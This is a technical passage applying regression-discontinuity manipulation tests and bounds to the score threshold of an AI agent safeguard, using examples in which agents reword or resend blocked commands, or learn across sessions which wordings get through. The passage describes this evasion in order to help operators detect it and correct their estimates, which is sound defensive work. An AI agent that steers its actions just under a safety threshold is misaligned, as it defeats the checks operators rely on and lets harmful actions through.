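Using the density test, McCrary found no jump at 50% in the vote shares of candidates for the US House of Representatives, but strong evidence of manipulation in votes on bills within the House. Members of the House vote publicly and deal with each other repeatedly, so they can bargain over a close vote and see whether others keep their side of the deal.

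A newer test measures how tightly the actions are packed. Firmin (2026), in *Testing Density Discontinuity Using Spacings*, takes the q actions closest to the threshold on each side and computes

T = reach below / (reach below + reach above)

where "reach" is the distance from the threshold to the furthest of the q actions. Equal densities give a T of about 0.5. In the log with the surplus, the nearest 1,000 actions below the threshold reach back 0.004 and the nearest 1,000 above reach up 0.005, so T is 0.44. That is well outside the range that chance would usually produce, about 0.48 to 0.52. The smooth log gives 0.49. With only 100 actions on each side, though, the usual range widens to about 0.43 to 0.57, and the test would probably miss the surplus.

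Firmin's test needs much weaker assumptions about the shape of the density than McCrary's does, which is useful if an agent's scores form spikes and kinks. The analyst still has to choose q, and in one deliberately difficult simulation, Firmin's rule of thumb for choosing it gave false alarms 61.6% of the time.

### When the count looks normal but isn't

If a test finds no significant sign of manipulation in a small log, that is only weak evidence that there was none. Suppose the log has 60 actions just below the threshold and 48 just above. The difference is not statistically significant, although the same ratio would be with 5,000 and 4,000 actions. The 90% interval for the ratio runs from 0.91 to 1.72, so the true surplus below the threshold could be as large as 72%.

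*Manipulation Tests in Regression Discontinuity Design* (Fitzgerald, 2025) reports 45 density tests on data from 36 publications, over 44% of which could not rule out a 50% jump in density at the threshold. Fitzgerald proposes putting the burden of proof on the researcher, who first decides how large a jump would be harmless and then has to show that the whole 90% confidence interval for the jump lies within that limit. This also helps with very large logs, where the ordinary test can flag a trivial jump. For example, 505,000 actions below the threshold and 500,000 above is a highly statistically significant difference, but a surplus of only 1%. The paper also provides a version of the test for clustered data, such as actions from the same session.

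The spacings test would be useless for a judge that gives whole-number scores from 0 to 100, since most neighboring actions would be tied. *Testing for Manipulation in the Regression Discontinuity Design* (2016) introduces Frandsen's test, which suits such scores. If the counts vary smoothly from one score to the next, the count at a given score should be predictable from its neighbors. In the simplest case, the counts at three neighboring scores follow a straight line, so the middle score has a third of the total. Suppose the threshold is 80 and a log has 2,100 actions at 78, 2,900 at 79 and 2,000 at 80. The middle score has 41% of them, which suggests that something is pushing actions to the last score that still passes.

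This test would be unreliable if the language model tends to give scores that are multiples of five. It might give 80 far more often than 79 whatever the agents do, which could hide a surplus at 79. The analyst could check whether the excess at 80 is similar to those at 70, 75 and 85, or look at scores from before the threshold existed.

*Manipulation testing based on Benford's Law for discrete scores* (Cerqueti and Ventura, 2026) proposes a more unusual test. Benford's law describes the first digits of numbers in many real data sets, where about 30% start with 1 and fewer than 5% start with 9. The test divides the cases on each side of the cutoff into nine groups in those proportions, with the largest group nearest the cutoff, and compares how far the groups extend on the two sides. Cases crowded against the cutoff on one side would make the nearest group there unusually narrow. The researcher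 does not have to choose a bandwidth, and several other choices are also avoided.

This method tests for symmetry, which is a problem for safeguards. In the smooth log above, counts rise with distance from the threshold on one side and fall on the other, so with enough data the method would flag the log even though nobody had manipulated anything. A judge that used only three different scores near the threshold also could not fill nine groups.

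More data does not help detect manipulation if movements in opposite directions cancel. McCrary gives the example of a summer school for pupils who fail a test, which helps half of them and harms the other half. Teachers who can tell whom it would help fail some pupils who barely passed and would benefit, and pass an equal number who barely failed and would be harmed. The numbers on each side stay the same, but the comparison makes summer school look good even if its average effect is zero.

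Agents have little reason to want a higher score, but the log can gain actions above the threshold in other ways. An agent might resend a blocked command unchanged, which adds another action at the same score if the safeguard's scoring is deterministic. A thousand such repeats just above 0.80 would bring the count there to 5,000 and hide the surplus below. Engineers might also add a rule that raises the scores of certain dangerous commands to at least 0.80. The analyst should therefore remove exact repeats before counting and use the model's score before any such rule changes it.

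### Features fixed before scoring

The analyst can also compare actions on the two sides of the threshold on traits that the score could not have affected, such as the age of the user's account, the version of the agent, and the type of task. If chance decides which side a borderline action lands on, none of these should jump at the threshold. For agents, it is also useful to check whether the action followed a block in the same session. If 22% of just-allowed actions did, compared with 4% of just-blocked ones, retries are clustering just below the threshold.

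Tool type is a good feature to check when the task determines the tool. It is less reliable when the agent can choose, since an agent might respond to a block by switching from a file tool to a shell command. The command's length and wording are even less reliable, because the agent can change them in response to a block too.

These checks can find sorting that the count misses. In the summer school example, a pupil's earlier response to extra teaching would probably differ between the two sides. But the checks work only for features that are in the log and related to the sorting. A log might show no difference in account age even if the most determined users, whether their accounts are new or old, all get their commands through.

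Running many checks also produces false alarms. With 20 unrelated features and the usual 5% significance level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will seem to jump. In an early draft of *Manipulation-Robust Regression Discontinuity Designs*, Ishihara and Sawada (2020) warned against running too many balance tests and argued that the density test matters more for detecting manipulation. *Donor's Deferral and Return Behavior* (2019), a study of blood donors, recommends starting with the density test and using differences in other features as further evidence.

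### Bounds on the harm rate

A density test may find no jump at the cutoff because the sample is small, and a real jump may be too small to matter much. Gerard, Rokkanen and Rothe (2020), in *Bounds on treatment effects in regression discontinuity designs*, therefore object to the common practice of going ahead if the test finds nothing and abandoning the cutoff if it finds a jump. They use the size of the jump to calculate how wrong the estimate could be.

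Their model divides the cases near the cutoff into two groups. For a safeguard, one group consists of actions that always end up below the threshold, because the agent would reword them if they scored any higher. The rest are ordinary actions, which could land on either side and for which the usual continuity assumption holds. Just-blocked actions are then all ordinary, while just-allowed actions are a mixture. Since ordinary actions should be equally common on both sides, any surplus below the threshold must come from the always-allowed group. Its share of the just-allowed actions is

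τ = 1 − f(c+) / f(c−)

With 5,000 actions just below the threshold, 4,000 just above and a flat density on each side, τ is 1 − 4,000/5,000, or 20%. So about 1,000 of the just-allowed actions are always-allowed and 4,000 are ordinary, and we can estimate this split without identifying which actions are in each group.

Now suppose that reviewers find harm in 3% of the just-allowed actions, or 150 of them. There are two extreme possibilities:

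- All 150 harmful actions are among the 1,000 always-allowed ones. The harm rate among ordinary actions is then 0/4,000, or zero.
- None of them are. The rate among ordinary actions is then 150/4,000, or 3.75%.

The harm rate for the just-blocked actions, which are all ordinary, must therefore lie between 0 and 3.75%. In the earlier example the true rate was 2%, because 70 of the 150 harmful actions were retries. In general, if p is the observed rate, the upper bound is p/(1 − τ), capped at 100%. The lower bound is (p − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if p is smaller than τ.

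When harm is rare, p will usually be smaller than τ, so the lower bound will be zero. The upper bound is still useful, since it is only a quarter higher than the observed rate when τ is 20%. The bounds are therefore better for justifying a higher threshold than a lower one. Suppose the break-even rate is 0.4%, as before, and the observed rate in a very large log is 0.3%. The upper bound is 0.375%, so blocks at the threshold are not justified even in the worst case. But if the observed rate is 3%, the operator cannot be sure that the true rate is above 0.4%, because the lower bound is still zero.

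An operator who observed a rate of 2% would have to show that τ was below 1.6% to be sure of that from the bounds alone. Even if the log had no surplus, ruling out one of that size would take at least 21,000 actions on each side, or about 83,000 if the analyst also had to fit the slopes. Nobody has to grade these actions, since the test uses only their scores.

Other information can raise the lower bound. Gerard and colleagues show that splitting the data by features measured beforehand can narrow the range. Suppose the tool comes with the task, and the surplus turns out to be entirely in shell commands:

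| | Just allowed | Harmful | Just blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell commands | 3,000 | 90 | 2,000 |
| Other tools | 2,000 | 60 | 2,000 |

The other tools show no surplus, so their 60 harmful actions all count as ordinary. Only the 90 harmful shell commands are in doubt. Between 60 and 150 of the 4,000 ordinary actions are therefore harmful, a rate of 1.5% to 3.75%. If direct harm is all that matters, this range is enough to conclude that the threshold should be lowered.

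Tokdar, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Density Discontinuity Regression*, give a method for estimating which features are associated with a larger surplus, holding the others constant. They applied it to shareholder votes on proposals from company managers, who win suspiciously many close votes. The surplus of narrow wins was larger when an influential advisory firm had opposed the proposal and smaller when many analysts followed the company. For proposals that the advisory firm opposed at large companies with few analysts, they estimated that the density just above the majority line could be more than 20 times the density just below. An operator could use the same method to see which tools, customers or agent versions are associated with a larger surplus.

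The bounds can be informative even when manipulation is obvious. Gerard and colleagues found significant sorting around an eligibility cutoff for unemployment insurance in Brazil, but their bounds still showed that taking up the insurance lengthened the period it covered by at least 35.4 days. They recommend using their confidence intervals whenever manipulation is conceivable, whether or not the density test finds a jump.

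All of this depends on the sorting being one-sided, meaning that every action that breaks the continuity assumption ends up on the allowed side. The unchanged repeats described above violate this condition and can make the bounds worse than having none. With 1,000 repeats in the log, there would be 5,000 actions on each side and τ would appear to be zero. The bounds would then shrink to a single figure of 3%, although the true rate for the distinct blocked actions was 2%.

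### Retries within a session

If the log contains every attempt and links each one to its session, the analyst can use only first attempts, which come before any block in that session. Gerard and colleagues discuss a similar case in a 2016 working-paper version. Officials visit households to calculate a poverty score, and households that fail to qualify for a benefit can ask for a second visit. If researchers see only the latest score, comparing households on either side of the cutoff is generally invalid. An analysis could be valid if it used the first scores, or the second scores of the households that failed the first time.

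For an agent, using the second scores would mean taking the commands it reworded after one block and comparing those just allowed with those just blocked. The comparison would show how much harm the second block prevents, provided the agent cannot steer the new score.

If the earlier attempts are missing from the log, the bounds may be all that can be estimated. In the earlier example of a persistent agent, a log with only the last attempts had 1,375 just-allowed actions, of which 3.5% did harm, and 625 just-blocked ones. The bounds are 0 and 7.8%, which contain the true rate of 1.8% but are too wide to be much help.

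Hiding the threshold does not solve the problem of retries. Ishihara and Sawada distinguish two ways manipulation can invalidate a comparison. People may control exactly where a score lands, or they may change only the scores that fell on one side of the threshold. An agent that doesn't know the threshold still knows when the safeguard has blocked it, and may retry only then. If the log keeps only last attempts, such retries are enough to invalidate the comparison.

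Ishihara and Sawada show that this can be a problem even without self-selection. Suppose students can't control their scores, and an examiner offers a retake to randomly chosen students who failed. Those who land near the pass mark on the second try may have started far below it, so they are probably weaker than students who were near it the first time. The retake also removes some first-time students from just below the pass mark, but none from just above. The two sides therefore contain different mixtures of first-time and retaking students.

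### Agents that learned in earlier sessions

Limiting the analysis to first attempts does not protect against manipulation once an agent has learned to get commands through without a retry. The density test can still reveal a surplus of commands just on the allowed side of the threshold, and the bounds still apply if the sorting is one-sided, but an operator may want a more precise answer than these methods give.

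One common response is the "doughnut" method, which drops the cases closest to the cutoff and extends a line fitted to those further away. An analyst might discard the actions scored between 0.78 and 0.80, fit a line to those between 0.74 and 0.78, and read off its height at 0.80. *Donut Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Noack and Rothe, 2023) shows that this adds substantial uncertainty. Under the earlier formulas, with 8,000 actions, a harm rate of about 2% and the same limit on curvature, leaving that gap raises the standard error from about 0.31 to 0.56 percentage points and the largest possible bias from about 0.13 to 0.73 percentage points.

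Gerard and colleagues' more basic objection is that the doughnut method estimates the effect for a population that may not exist. Suppose that without steering, 5,000 actions would have scored just above the threshold, and 150 (3%) would have done harm. The agent rewords 1,000 of these actions, including 70 of the harmful ones, and gets them through. The safeguard blocks the other 4,000, of which 80 (2%) would have done harm. The doughnut method extends the pattern from lower scores, so at best it recovers the 3%, but 2% of the actual blocks prevent harm.

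The 3% could help a developer who is about to stop the steering and wants to know what effect the threshold will have afterwards. Even then, the gap must be wide enough to contain all the steered actions, and an agent that leaves itself a safety margin may aim well below 0.78. Noack and Rothe also provide a formal test of whether the ordinary and doughnut estimates differ, and this test may be the better use of the method here.

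Singh and Stewart (2025), in *Placebo Discontinuity Design*, try to correct the bias instead. They discuss Israeli schools, which must split a year group of more than 40 pupils into two classes. A capable head teacher may find a 41st pupil to get the extra class, and capable heads may also run better schools. Test scores would then jump at the cutoff even if smaller classes had no effect. Last year's test scores should also reflect the head's ability, but this year's class size cannot have affected them. Singh and Stewart call such a measure a placebo outcome. Any jump in it at the cutoff shows how much the schools on the two sides differ.

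For a safeguard, the placebo outcome could be how often each customer's agents did harm before the safeguard began blocking anything. Suppose that this earlier rate was 1.5% for customers with just-allowed actions and 1.0% for those with just-blocked ones, and that each extra point of earlier harm goes with two extra points of harm now. The corrected harm rate for the just-blocked actions is

3.0% − 2 × (1.5% − 1.0%) = 2.0%

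The multiplier is hard to find because past harm is only a rough guide to how a customer's agents behave now. Singh and Stewart estimate it with a second variable, called a placebo treatment, which shifts the score but has no other connection to the outcome. In the schools example, this is the number of pupils whose birth dates allow them to move between year groups. An operator could create a placebo treatment by randomly switching between equivalent versions of the safeguard's instructions, if the versions gave slightly different scores.

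This method assumes that the placebo outcome captures the relevant differences between customers, and that nobody completely controls their score. If some agents always get below the threshold, they have no blocked actions just above it to compare. So the correction suits agents that have become better at avoiding blocks but still sometimes fail.

Operators can also try to prevent the learning. McCrary notes that manipulation can matter when people know the rule, want a particular result and have time to adjust. Gerard and colleagues make a similar point about the poverty score. If the formula is secret, households may misreport their income or assets, but they cannot be sure of qualifying, so the comparison can remain valid.

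Keeping the threshold secret probably works less well against agents. A developer who copies the public sample setting of 0.7 has not hidden much. More importantly, an agent trained on past blocks can learn which wordings get through even if it never sees the threshold or a score.

Varying the threshold should be more effective. Suppose the system draws a new threshold for each session, uniformly at random between 0.76 and 0.84. An action scored 0.81 then has a 62.5% chance of being blocked, and one scored 0.79 has a 37.5% chance. Rewording a command to lower its score from 0.81 to 0.79 reduces the risk of a block by 25 percentage points, compared with 100 under a fixed threshold of 0.80. The agent still gains from a lower score, but it has no particular score to aim for.

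If each draw applies for a whole session, the analyst can compare sessions directly, as with the randomized blocks described earlier. The analyst should still use first attempts, because an agent can react to a block whatever the threshold is. The drawback is that some actions above 0.80 will run. If there are 2,000 actions for each 0.01 of score, about 2,000 that a fixed threshold would have blocked will run, and about as many below 0.80 will be blocked. If 2% of actions are harmful at every score, this would allow about 40 more harmful actions above 0.80 and prevent about 40 below it. If harm rises with the score, the added harm will exceed the harm prevented.
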